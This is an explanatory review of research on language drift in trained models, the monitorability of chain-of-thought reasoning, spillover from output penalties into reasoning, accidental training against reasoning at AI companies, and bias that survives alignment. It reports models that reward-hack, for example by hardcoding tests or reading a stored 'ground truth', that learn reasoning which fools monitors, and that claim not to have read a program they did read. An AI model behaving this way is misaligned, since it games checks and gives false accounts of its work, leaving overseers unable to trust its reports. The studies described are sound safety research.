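If "best for occasional use" becomes more common during training with a penalty on "faulty", it may be a euphemism for "faulty" or may just happen to occur in good answers. To show that the penalty caused the increase, the developer needs to compare this run with a second one that has the same tasks and rewards but no penalty.

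Training can change a model's language even when no penalty applies to that language. Semantic drift is gradual change in what an expression means or in how a system uses words. People who train language models usually use the term "language drift", which also covers changes in grammar and readability. Spillover occurs when a penalty applied only to one channel, such as the final answer, changes another, such as the reasoning.

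### Negotiating agents

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained programs to bargain in English. Two agents saw the same collection of books, hats and balls and had to divide it. Each item was worth a different number of points to each agent, and neither knew the other's values. The agents first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. One agent then practised against another, with its score as the reward.

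The reward depended only on the deal, so English brought no more reward than any other code that both agents understood. When the researchers updated both agents, their language diverged from human language, so the researchers trained only one and left the other fixed after training it to imitate people. They also returned to imitation training after every four reinforcement-learning updates.

Some drift remained. Lewis and colleagues found that perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting what people wrote, rose from 5.47 to 5.86 after reinforcement learning. They caution that the trained agent may have made different bargaining choices without writing worse English. It did bargain better, averaging 7.1 points against the imitator's 4.2.

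Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, found the same problem in agents that already produced natural language before being trained on a translation game. Fluency alone doesn't guarantee that words keep their meanings, and communication worked best when training encouraged both fluent English and a connection between words and images.

Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, distinguish three kinds of drift.

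| Kind of drift | What changes | In the blender example |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Grammar and fluency | The assistant writes "motor motor not day" |
| Semantic | What words refer to | The assistant writes "lid" when it means the motor |
| Pragmatic | What a correct sentence conveys in context | "It comes in red" is true, but the assistant's training partner has learned to take it as a warning |

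In experiments by Lazaridou and colleagues, a speaker described one of two pictures and a listener tried to identify which one. One type of speaker could only choose among 20 captions from a model trained on human descriptions. This protects the grammar, but if the speaker and listener learn together, they could still come to use an ordinary caption in a way only they understand. The researchers also tried keeping the listener fixed, which they expected to reduce drift.

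Training a model with private reasoning resembles the setup that Lewis and colleagues abandoned. The same model writes the reasoning and uses it to produce the answer, so training changes both how it writes the text and how it uses it, and the text doesn't have to be intelligible to any fixed partner.

### Odd vocabulary in reasoning models

*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) gives examples from recent models. Users have built translators for "Claudish", the peculiar style of Anthropic's Claude models. One turns "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" into "Only owners can merge". Claudish is irritating but understandable. Reasoning text from OpenAI's GPT-5, uncovered in an evaluation by the research organisation METR, contains fragments such as "Ear illusions" that seem unrelated to the task.

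Some strange passages may still contribute to a model's performance. Sullivan and Koller cite a 2025 study by Jose in which removing illegible passages from models' reasoning considerably reduced performance. They also describe DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese model that mixed Chinese and English in its reasoning. Penalising this made the text easier to read but lowered performance.

Companies have begun to report on the problem. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviews what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October. In one incident report, OpenAI printed plain-language interpretations beside its agents' reasoning, presumably because readers would have struggled with the original.

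However, odd language and poor monitorability are separate problems. OpenAI reported a substantial fall in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, which can solve long mathematics problems without writing out its working. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models, although Argon's reasoning remained legible.

### Whether reward makes language drift

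Sullivan and Koller study training that rewards only a correct final answer. They define language drift as

LD(π) = average over prompts of KL(P_HL ‖ π)

where π is the model and P_HL is the distribution of reasoning and answers that people would write. They prove that answer-only training sets no upper limit on this quantity, because a correct answer earns the same reward whatever reasoning came before it. Training a model to imitate a fixed set of examples does set a limit. The proof shows what can happen, not what usually does, and it leaves out the anchor to the starting policy, which would charge the model for drifting.

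They also prove that limiting drift limits the reward a model can reach, and conclude that frontier models may have to become harder to read. The conclusion is stronger than the proof, because their definition also counts better answers as drift. Suppose people answer a question correctly 80% of the time, and a model does so 99.9% of the time after reasoning in ordinary English. The drift in the answers alone is

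0.8 · ln(0.8/0.999) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.001) ≈ 0.88

If the model's accuracy rises to 99.9999%, the drift rises to about 2.26, although the wording of the reasoning hasn't changed.

Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that changes in the answers can account for the whole result. They reply that if a model reaches correct answers through the mistaken reasoning that people would write, the reasoning must have acquired a new meaning. But the model might have stopped relying on that reasoning, or it might have found a clear argument that people had missed, which their definition would still count as drift.

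Their experiments give more direct evidence. They trained three small models on school arithmetic, using either reinforcement learning on the answers or imitation of worked solutions, with five random seeds for each. Three other models then read part of the reasoning, without the question, and guessed the trained model's answer. Reasoning counted as more legible if the answer was easier to guess from it.

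| Model | Correct before training | Correct after reinforcement learning | Legibility compared with imitation training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 8% | 23% | −0.24 |
| Gemma | 3% | 12% | −0.17 |
| Qwen | 61% | 79% | +0.02 |

The reasoning became harder to follow in the two models that had to learn most of the task. Qwen could already solve many of the problems, and much of its improvement came from learning to stop after giving an answer. Sullivan and Koller therefore suggest that drift is a side effect of discovering new ways to solve a task. The results were similar when they compared versions with roughly equal accuracy.

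Separate runs of Llama and Gemma also drifted in different directions, since models trained by reinforcement learning were worse at following one another's reasoning than models trained by imitation were. A model from one run may therefore be poor at interpreting the reasoning of a model from another.

Three models are too few to establish the pattern. The reading test is also biased against reasoning that leaves out facts from the question, even if it is in normal English, because the readers never saw the question. The human solutions used in imitation training probably repeat more of those facts.

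### Readable reasoning that reveals less

A model's reasoning can also remain in good English while becoming less useful for predicting its answer. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, measured this with mutual information. For a prompt X, reasoning Z and output O, it is

I(O; Z | X) = average of log(π(O | Z, X)/π(O | X))

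The numerator is the output's probability given both the prompt and the reasoning, and the denominator is its probability given only the prompt. If the reasoning adds no information about the output beyond the prompt, the result is zero.

To estimate it, the researchers have the model write 16 attempts at the same problem. They compare the probability of an output after its own reasoning with its average probability after all 16 pieces of reasoning. Suppose an answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.1 after each of the other 15. The average is about 0.144, so the estimate is log(0.8/0.144), or about 1.7. If all 16 make the answer equally likely, the estimate is zero. They then divide the estimate by the length of the output.

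High mutual information doesn't guarantee that a monitor can detect cheating. If Y records whether the output cheats, then

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X)

Only the first term on the right concerns cheating. The total might be high because the reasoning reveals every variable name in a program, even if it doesn't reveal whether the program cheats. Anwar and colleagues prove that reading the reasoning can improve the best possible monitor's accuracy by at most √(2·I(Y; Z | X)).

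Models were trained on three tasks with flawed rewards. Some runs used only the task reward, while others also rewarded the model when a monitor found no cheating in its reasoning.

| Task | How the model could cheat | Task reward alone | With added monitor pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short Python programs | Write code that passes only the two visible tests | No obfuscation reported | Reasoning became less informative |
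| Difficult mathematics | Give any negative number | Reasoning became less informative | The loss was greater |
| Translating theorems into Lean, a formal language | Write any statement that compiles, even an empty one | Reasoning became less informative | The loss was greater |

When trained on the task reward alone, the mathematics model often wrote what looked like a serious attempt, with correct intermediate steps, and then gave an answer that exploited the flaw, even though it had not been penalised for mentioning the flaw. This probably happened because the model no longer needed its reasoning, since any negative number earned full reward.

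The monitor pressure caused further harm, which we can tell only because the researchers also trained models without it. In the programming task, the pressure reduced cheating for about the first 400 steps. The model then learned to write reasoning that fooled the monitor, and cheating returned.

The reasoning remained easy to read in every condition, with a judge model giving the final versions at least 3.9 out of 4 for legibility. The judge also scored coverage, meaning how completely the reasoning explains the answer. In the mathematics task, coverage was 2.1 with the task reward alone and 3.3 with monitor pressure, but the monitor detected cheating less accurately under pressure, so reasoning can look more complete and still be more misleading.

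The researchers made it easier for the models to discover how to cheat by giving the mathematics model hints and training the programming model on some examples of cheating beforehand. In the Lean task, mutual information was almost uncorrelated with the monitor's accuracy.

Anwar and colleagues then rewarded high mutual information directly while keeping the monitor pressure. Cheating disappeared in the programming task, never developed in the mathematics task and became less common in the Lean task. However, the measure uses the model's own probabilities, so a code that only the model understands can score highly. In a further test designed to encourage such codes, a small model in one run produced heavily coded reasoning and the highest mutual information of all, but usually got the answer wrong.

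Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, found a similar gap between reasoning and output. In one task, they told models to keep answers within a word limit but rewarded them for exceeding it. Some answers were three times too long, although the reasoning was mostly about staying within the limit. Across this and two other tasks, 87% of outputs followed the flawed reward instead of the stated task, and a monitor flagged only 18% of those cases from the reasoning. Models trained on the correct reward broke the stated rule in 5% of outputs.

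They suggest that models reason mainly about what the prompt mentions. To test a remedy, they had another model infer from scored examples what earned a high reward, then added its description to the training prompts. The trained models then often mentioned the flawed reward in their reasoning, and monitorability rose by 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure. A model can therefore fail to mention a flaw even without any pressure to hide it.

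### Spillover from answers to reasoning

Many developers penalise a model's answers but avoid penalising its reasoning. Two explanations have been proposed for why penalising the answers might change the reasoning anyway.

One possible reason for spillover is that the same network writes a model's answers and its other text. Training that makes a phrase less likely in answers may therefore make it less likely everywhere, much as ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins spread beyond the personality that had been rewarded for it.

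Reasoning also influences the answer that follows. Reinforcement learning usually rewards a whole attempt, so reasoning that tends to lead to acceptable answers becomes more common. In Yan and Hewitt's training method, for example, all the reasoning and answer tokens in an attempt get the same credit.

Suppose the shop assistant's reasoning mentions the blender's fault half the time. The answer names the fault 60% of the time after such reasoning and 20% of the time after other reasoning. If the reward is 0 for an answer that names the fault and 1 for any other answer, the average reward is 0.4 after reasoning that mentions the fault and 0.8 after other reasoning. Training then favours reasoning that doesn't mention the fault, although no monitor reads the reasoning.

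The formula for anchored training shows how far this would go. The final weight of each kind of reasoning is its starting probability times the average of exp(r/β) over the answers that follow it. With β = 0.2, the averages are

- 0.4 · exp(5) + 0.6 ≈ 60 for reasoning that mentions the fault
- 0.8 · exp(5) + 0.2 ≈ 119 for other reasoning

The share of reasoning that mentions the fault therefore falls from 50% to about 34%. Some mentions remain because the model can mention the fault in its reasoning and leave it out of the answer. If reasoning about the fault led to an answer naming it 99% of the time, the share would fall to about 2%. The effect is strongest when a model tends to repeat its reasoning in its answer.

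### Penalties on "detector" and "ground truth"

Researchers tested for spillover by training a small model, Qwen3-4B, on puzzles. In one puzzle, the model learned which objects had activated a detector and had to predict whether a new object would. The training penalised the word "detector" in the answer but not in the reasoning. The word became much less common in the reasoning too, and in some runs it disappeared.

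In another experiment, the model had access to a computer with a program that checked its answer. The researchers had altered the correct answer so that honest work could not produce it. To pass, the model had to read the stored answer, which the program labelled "ground truth", or change the program to accept anything.

When training penalised "ground truth" in the visible answers, the phrase almost vanished from the reasoning. The model still read the stored answer and passed just as often.

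The researchers also replaced the penalty on words with a judge, GPT-4.1-mini, that penalised any talk of reading the checking program. The judge didn't see the model's reasoning or commands. Over training, the model discussed reading the program less in both its answers and its reasoning. In most attempts, it read the program and, in the same turn, wrote that it couldn't read it. This didn't happen in runs without the penalty.

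The judge penalty lowered the pass rate by an average of 11 percentage points. The loss may have been temporary. A run four times as long passed 87% of the time, above the earlier average of 82.6%, while its reasoning hardly mentioned reading the program.

Both word penalties worked on the first attempt, unlike most runs of the coin experiment. The coin model had to replace letters it needed, while this model could often leave a phrase out.

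In a variant of the detector experiment, one model wrote the reasoning and another wrote the answer. This split sometimes preserved the word "detector" in the reasoning, but results varied widely between runs. If shared habits were the only cause of spillover, using two models should have prevented it. The second cause remains, because the reasoning model still gets more reward when its text leads the other model to write an acceptable answer.

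### Whether a missing phrase is a missing thought

When "ground truth" disappears from the reasoning, the model may be expressing the idea in other words, using it without writing it down, or no longer using it. In the computer experiment, the model kept reading the stored answer, which rules out the third possibility. The judge experiment suggests that the model did more than switch to synonyms, since the judge looked for any discussion of reading the program.

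A model can represent an idea that never appears in its reasoning. Interpretability tools examine a model's internal activity. In about 29% of transcripts from behavioural testing, they indicated that Claude Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested without writing this down, according to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*. As with the white-bear probes, this signal alone doesn't show that the idea affected the model's behaviour.

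In its April 2026 risk assessment of Mythos Preview, Anthropic expresses little confidence that any leading model's written reasoning fully shows how it reaches an answer. It makes the narrower claim that Mythos Preview doesn't appear to hide reasoning it does step by step in the text. If the text leaves out an important fact, the model probably has to process that fact internally, which limits how complex its reasoning about it can be.

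To support this claim, Anthropic replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase and found no loss of performance. This is evidence against a code hidden in the exact wording, but the test cannot detect anything the original text left out, because the paraphrase would leave it out too.

Leaving steps out of written reasoning can make a model less accurate. When Anwar and colleagues rewarded a small model for correct answers that a monitor expected to be wrong, it did some steps internally instead of writing them out. Its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 60%.

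The significance of a missing phrase depends on the task. A model can easily copy a stored answer without discussing it. If it stops writing down a long calculation and still gets the right answer, either it can now do the calculation internally or the text contains the calculation in another form.

### Reasoning that companies graded by accident

OpenAI and Anthropic both try to avoid training on scores that depend on a model's reasoning, but both have accidentally trained on such scores. OpenAI built a system to detect these errors, used it to check past training runs, and found that several models had been affected. It disclosed the error in May 2026.

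OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability over the affected stages. It also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, which provides a comparison that most claims about disguise lack, and the monitorability score was unaffected. It did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Anthropic reported a larger error in the training of Claude Mythos Preview, where reward programs had access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes. These episodes covered graphical interface use, office work and a small set of science and engineering tasks. Anthropic is uncertain how much the error changed the model's reasoning, but thinks it plausibly had some effect on the model's ability to reason out of view or keep secrets. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

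Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* identifies two further cases. A separate error exposed less than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. Opus 4's reasoning had also been exposed, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether avoiding this was a priority.

Redwood argues that inspecting 100 random inputs to the reward programs would probably have revealed the error, which affected 8% of episodes. An inspection of that size would miss such an error only about once in 4,000 times (0.92^100 ≈ 0.0002), but it would find an error affecting 0.01% of episodes only about 1% of the time. For smaller errors, Redwood suggests an automatic test that changes only the reasoning in an episode and checks whether the reward changes.

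### What OpenAI's evidence can rule out

Redwood Research warned that OpenAI's general measure could miss a rare change, but estimated that the evidence removed about 80% of the concern the accident would otherwise have caused. The evidence makes a large, easily measured effect unlikely.

Small effects are harder to rule out, partly because graders are inconsistent. OpenAI found that graders who could see the reasoning agreed with graders who couldn't about as often as two graders who couldn't see it agreed with each other when their prompts differed slightly. If slightly rewording the prompt changes 3% of scores, for example, this comparison can't detect that seeing the reasoning changed 1%.

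Redwood calculates that in a run of ten trillion tokens where the affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts, changing 1% of those scores would affect 1.5 billion tokens. Redwood treats this as a rough calculation because companies don't publish the size of their runs and nobody has shown that the effect on reasoning grows in proportion to the number of affected scores.

OpenAI also tested how much grading it takes to change various properties of the reasoning. All but one of these experiments used more affected samples than the accident did for any released model. Redwood found this persuasive for the properties OpenAI tested, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. Grading might affect rare statements about dangerous goals differently, and Redwood would like OpenAI to test them.

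Redwood estimated a chance of perhaps 3% that the accident had taught the models to suppress such statements. Even if it had, a model's reasoning might still reveal a harmful plan when the model tried to carry it out. The main loss would be earlier evidence that the model had dangerous goals, and later models trained on its outputs could also learn to suppress such statements.

Redwood Research thinks spillover and training on earlier models' outputs could plausibly have changed the reasoning more than the accident did. In its article on Anthropic, one author makes a similar guess about Claude models, which seem to put less of their reasoning into the text than OpenAI's models do. Claude models don't strongly separate reasoning from answers, and sometimes reason in the answer itself, so training on answers may also shape the reasoning. If this is right, keeping graders away from the reasoning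 won't be enough to keep it informative.

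## Suppressed statements and surviving associations: the evidence on bias

For years, developers have trained language models not to make racist or sexist statements. Researchers have tested many of these models for the associations behind such statements. An association is a statistical tendency, such as giving "lazy" a higher probability after one kind of text than after another.

An association can survive training without any disguise. Suppose the shop trains its assistant never to tell customers that the blender is faulty, but also uses the assistant to choose products for a catalogue. The assistant left the blender out of the catalogue before the training and still does. This is incomplete removal, because the training never covered the catalogue and so did not reward leaving the blender out as a way around the ban. The monitor never covered this behaviour either, whereas in a case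 of disguise it used to catch the behaviour and no longer does.

### Judging speakers by their dialect

Linguists developed the matched-guise technique to study prejudice. Listeners hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted this technique for language models in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They paired each of 2,019 tweets in African American English with a translation into Standard American English, such as "they be feelin too real" with "they feel too real".

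They put each version into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and measured the probability of various adjectives as the next word. The prompts never mentioned race. The score for an adjective x is

q(x) = average over pairs of log(P(x | African American version)/P(x | Standard American version))

A positive score means that the model associates the adjective more with African American English. The researchers also tested tweets that were not translations of one another and got similar results. The newest of the 12 models they tested was GPT-4, so their figures are for models that are now old.

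The dialect affected judgments about jobs and crime. The models associated African American English most with occupations such as cook, soldier and guard, and least with occupations such as psychologist, professor and economist. In invented trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of speakers of African American English and 62.1% of speakers of Standard American English. When told that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of the first group and 22.8% of the second.

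To see what training on human feedback had changed, Hofmann and colleagues also compared GPT-3, which OpenAI trained without such feedback, with its successor GPT-3.5. People had rated each adjective from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive), and the table gives the average rating of the five adjectives each model associated most strongly with the group or dialect.

| Prompt | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
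|---|---|---|
| Names African Americans (overt) | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Gives only text in the dialect (covert) | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The gap between the two rows grew from 1.37 to 2.08 because the overt associations improved while the covert associations did not change significantly. Hofmann and colleagues correctly write that feedback training exacerbates the discrepancy, but this comparison doesn't show that the training made the covert prejudice worse.

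They suggest this happens because developers know about overt racism and filter or penalise it, but common feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally.

### Later tests of dialect

GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 may differ in more than human feedback, so in *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) did the preference training themselves. They applied three methods to Llama 3 8B, mostly with a public dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, and measured the associations before and after.

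None of the methods changed the covert pattern much. It also persisted with longer training, other datasets, a different base model and training examples translated into African American English. The overt associations were easier to change, but they were negative in every model tested. These models therefore did not combine favourable overt associations with negative covert ones, as those in Hofmann and colleagues' study did. Barnhart and colleagues caution that overt measurements are noisy because there are few words for racial groups to test.

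*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) used the same 2,019 pairs to test three newer models, including DeepSeek-V3. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. They favoured Standard American English by a small to moderate amount when rating tweets one at a time. The difference usually grew when they were given both versions together, by an average of 52% for DeepSeek-V3.

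In side-by-side comparisons, telling the models each tweet's dialect often increased the difference further. Kondapally and colleagues see this as contradicting the earlier finding that overt bias is milder. However, Hofmann and colleagues named a racial group without giving any text in the dialect, while the newer prompts included a text and labelled its dialect. A model could describe African Americans favourably in general and still give a lower rating to a tweet labelled as African American English.

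The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B to give both versions of a tweet the score it had originally given the Standard American one. When the model rated tweets alone, this reduced the difference between the two versions' scores on about half of the traits. When it rated them side by side, the difference shrank on four traits and grew on eight. Training aimed directly at the association removed only part of it, mainly in the setting that the training had covered.

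Some of what looks like prejudice may come from unfamiliar text. In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) asked ten open models to judge people as tenants, neighbours and roommates from 260 sentences in four varieties of English. The average q for negative adjectives was 0.154 for African American English, meaning these adjectives were about 17% more probable than after the Standard American version. The average was 0.123 for Nigerian Pidgin and −0.167 for Nigerian Standard English, so on this measure the models treated Nigerian Standard English more favourably than Standard American English.

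These effects are small, only modestly larger than those the researchers found when they replaced the dialect with a trivial fact, such as whether a person likes red or blue. For Nigerian Pidgin, the probabilities of "loud" and "quiet" rose by similar amounts in the roommate test, which doesn't look like a coherent stereotype.

Abdullah and Orji also found that the models were worst at predicting text in the two varieties they judged most harshly. The correlation is 0.92, but it is based on only four averages, one for each variety. Hofmann and colleagues had tested a similar explanation with Appalachian English and artificially garbled text, and concluded that a general bias against non-standard English couldn't adequately account for their results. Unfamiliarity may still explain some of the effect.

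### Passing an explicit test

Researchers can test for an association by using dialect instead of naming the group, or by naming the group but asking for something that doesn't look like an opinion. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) began with GPT-4, which did well on existing tests. When questions invited a stereotype but lacked the information needed for an answer, GPT-4 correctly chose "not enough info" 98% of the time.

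They then adapted a psychological test of how quickly people pair words with social groups. The model receives a shuffled list of words and writes one of two names after each. For example, it might choose between Julia and Ben for seven words about weddings and seven about offices. The score is the share of wedding words given to Julia, plus the share of office words given to Ben, minus 1. A score of 0 means no bias, and a score of 1 means Julia got all the wedding words and Ben all the office words. If Julia gets three of the seven wedding words and Ben six of the seven office words, the score is 3/7 + 6/7 − 1 ≈ 0.29.

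Bai and colleagues tested eight models and found biased associations for 19 of 21 stereotypes. In one response, GPT-4 paired all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant ones with "black". The models tended to link gay people with positive words, however, so not every association disadvantaged the marginalised group.

The test forces a choice, so a slight preference repeated for each word can produce an extreme score. It also doesn't distinguish between knowing a stereotype and acting on it. Bai and colleagues therefore asked the models to make decisions, such as which of Julia and Ben should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. The decisions were biased too, though less strongly. In GPT-4, each additional point on the word test multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7. For this comparison, GPT-4 did both tasks in a single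 prompt, so its word pairings may have influenced its decisions.

As with dialect, comparisons brought out more bias. When GPT-4 was asked about one person at a time, 91% of its responses were approving of women studying science and 100% were approving of women studying the humanities.

The models refused about 20% of the decision tasks, mostly those about guilt and weapons, and none of the word tasks. This is consistent with training that removed the bias only partly. The models had learned to refuse some requests that sounded dangerous or discriminatory, but a list of words to label did not sound like either.

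Later studies have found the same gap in other areas. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) reports that seven models showed no bias when asked directly, but usually paired negative words with "transgender" and positive ones with "cisgender". *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* found an average score of 0.38 on a medical version of the word test. The small Qwen3-0.6B scored 0.22 and the much larger DeepSeek-Chat 0.47, so greater capability did not remove the associations. By contrast, *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reran the word test with and without reasoning before the answer, and found that reasoning selectively reduced the bias.

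### When a model treats race as colour

Bai and colleagues could not examine GPT-4's internal activations. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) studied Llama 3, an open model available in versions from before and after alignment. Alignment is the further training that makes a model helpful and discourages harmful answers. The study's 9,232 prompts either asked the model to pair "black" and "white" with words for good and bad qualities, guilt and innocence, or weapons and harmless objects, or asked how far it agreed with such a pairing.

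| Test of Llama 3 70B | Before alignment | After alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with stated stereotypes about "black" | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Paired "black" with the negative word | 64.1% | 91.4% |

An unbiased model would score near 0% in the first row and 50% in the second. Alignment nearly ended agreement with the stereotype but made the pairing more common.

"Black" and "white" can mean races or colours. When the researchers replaced them with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the aligned model made the biased pairing only 38.5% of the time. When they made clear that the words meant colours, it made the pairing 93.6% of the time, almost the same rate as for the ambiguous words. The aligned model seemed to treat "black" and "white" in the word test as colours.

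To check this, the researchers copied the activations for these words from the pairing test into a new prompt that asked whether a word referred to race or colour. In the smaller Llama 3 8B, activations from the aligned version made "colour" more likely than "race", while those from the original version made the two about equally likely. Sun and colleagues suggest that the safety training takes effect when the model represents race, so it does not stop a model that represents only colour from making the pairing.

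The researchers then made race easier for the aligned 8B model to recognise. Inserting activations from the phrase "Race: black and white" reduced biased pairings from 97.3% to 71.2%. Training the model on 431 examples that treated the ambiguous words as racial reduced them to 42.4%. The training also reduced the model's agreement with stated stereotypes, from 61.1% to 11.5% when they changed only the early layers.

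The starting figure of 61.1% weakens the explanation, because the researchers looked for the mechanism in a model that still agreed with most explicit stereotypes rather than in the 70B model, which had nearly stopped doing so. The training examples also taught the model to write about racial disparities, which may have made its answers more careful even if it had already represented race.

The rise to 91.4% is also hard to interpret. Sun and colleagues count a pairing as biased if a reader could plausibly take it as racial. But if the aligned model treats "black" as a colour, some of the rise may come from the colour's unpleasant associations, such as darkness, rather than from stronger prejudice against people. A reader could still find the answer racist. The result suggests that suppressing a concept can make a model worse at recognising when the concept matters.

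### Debiased word vectors

Researchers encountered incomplete removal several years before ChatGPT existed. Earlier language systems represented each word by a vector, a list of numbers, and gave similar vectors to words that people use in similar contexts. These vectors contained stereotypes. One common measure of a word's gender bias was

bias(w) = w · (he − she)

which is positive for words whose vectors lie closer to "he" and negative for those closer to "she". A popular method of debiasing set this quantity to zero for words such as "nurse" that have no gender by definition.

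In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested word vectors debiased by two different methods. They took the 500 words most associated with men and the 500 most associated with women before debiasing, and clustered them into two groups by similarity. The groups still matched the original gender associations with 92.5% accuracy for the first method and 85.6% for the second, compared with about 100% before debiasing. A classifier trained on 1,000 words predicted the original associations of 4,000 others with 88.9% and 96.5% accuracy, respectively.

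To see why so much remained, suppose "nurse" and "receptionist" have vectors of length 1 and a similarity of 0.60, and each has a component of 0.2 in the gender direction. Removing that component subtracts 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 from their similarity. Rescaling the vectors to length 1 then gives a similarity of 0.56/0.96, or about 0.58. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is nearly as close to "receptionist" as before.

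Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the gender direction measures the bias but doesn't determine it. They describe the remaining bias as hidden, but debiasing left it largely unchanged. "Nurse" and "receptionist" were similar before debiasing and stayed about as similar afterward.

### An adversary that stopped detecting race

Training against a detector more closely resembles the experiments with monitors. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained a network to predict whether a tweet was positive or negative. They trained a second network, the adversary, to predict the author's race from the first network's internal representation of the tweet, and also trained the first network to make the adversary fail. The race labels were estimates based largely on dialect.

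By the end, the adversary was right 49.0% of the time, no better than chance. The researchers then trained a new classifier of the same design on the finished representations.

| Classifier predicting race | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| New classifier, network trained without an adversary | 64.5% |
| Adversary, at the end of training | 49.0% |
| New classifier, same tweets | 56.0% |
| New classifier, unseen tweets | 59.7% |

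On the same tweets, the training cut the new classifier's advantage over chance from 14.5 points to 6, so it removed much but not all of the information. Using five adversaries at once lowered the new classifier's accuracy to 54.8%. With ten, the network could no longer learn its main task.

An adversary that performs at chance is therefore weak evidence of removal, as is a probe that stops firing during training. But the leftover information isn't necessarily disguised. The tweets were balanced so that race did not help to predict whether a tweet was positive, so training on that task put little pressure on the network to preserve information about race. Elazar and Goldberg also found that the tweets their new classifiers consistently got right contained rarer words than the tweets on which they disagreed. They suggest that these words appeared too rarely for training to remove their connection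 with race. This can't be the whole explanation, because most of the information came from the part of the network that combines words rather than from the vectors for individual words.

### Ruling out incomplete removal

Under the formula for anchored training, outputs with equal rewards keep their starting proportions, so if every answer to a prompt gets the same reward, the best policy for that prompt is the starting policy. A model trained never to insult African Americans, but never trained on texts in their dialect, would therefore keep its associations with the dialect unchanged. In practice, training on some prompts can change a model's answers to others, but Barnhart and colleagues' results suggest that this effect is small here.

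Timing can distinguish incomplete removal from disguise. A leftover association should exist before the constraint and stay about as strong or weaken afterwards, whereas a substitute should appear or become more common after the constraint begins. GPT-3's covert associations, which were already strongly negative and hardly changed in GPT-3.5, fit the first pattern. The coin experiment fits the second, because the model did not use S to record heads until training penalised the ordinary words.

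The research on bias provides only limited evidence about euphemisms and codes. Nobody had penalised the responses measured in the dialect and word-pairing tests, so the models did not need substitutes for them. The studies show that a model can stop stating a stereotype and still make decisions that reflect it, but not that a ban on stereotypes leads a model to express them in code.

Biased pairings in Llama 3 70B became much more common after alignment, but this rise doesn't prove that bias was being disguised. The aligned model used the same two words as before and probably took them to mean colours, so the rise most likely didn't come from a code or a new euphemism.

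## Testing for removal and acting on the cause

If a developer penalises a concept and the monitor stops firing, the model may have dropped the concept or disguised it, or the monitor may not work at all. In *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, Zhou and Tao trained models that all got very low monitor scores but behaved very differently from one another.

They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on short programming problems. Each prompt included one test, and the reward was based on passing it, with deductions for length and format. Two more tests for each problem were not used in the prompt or the reward. A program could therefore earn the reward by just returning the expected answer to the visible test, which programmers call hardcoding.

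Zhou and Tao based two of their monitors on timing, because a model that hardcodes an answer can settle on it at the start of its reasoning. For one, they cut off the reasoning after the first quarter, made the model write a program immediately, and repeated this four times. The score was the share of these early programs that matched the model's final program. The other monitor combined cuts at five points. Training penalised any attempt that settled on its answer earlier than the average of eight attempts at the same problem.

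Both monitors had passed a check on saved answers, scoring a hack above a non-hack attempt about three times out of four. In the table, a hack is a program that passed the visible test but failed a hidden one.

| Monitor in training | Run | Median score | Hacks | Passed every test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 | 98% | 0% |
| Five cuts | 1 | 0 | 16% | 42% |
| Five cuts | 2 | 0 | 94% | 1% |
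| Five cuts | 3 | 0 | 88% | 3% |
| One cut | 1 | 0 | 93% | 1% |
| One cut | 2 | 0 | 13% | 30% |
| One cut | 3 | 0 | 9% | 34% |

Among the six runs with a median score of zero, the hacking rate ranged from 9% to 94%. The two monitors measure different quantities, so it is fairer to compare runs under the same monitor. Those runs differed only in random seed, yet their hacking rates varied nearly as widely. The average score did not predict the hacking rate any better. With one cut, the run that hacked most had the lowest average score, 0.02, compared with 0.13 and 0.15 for the others.

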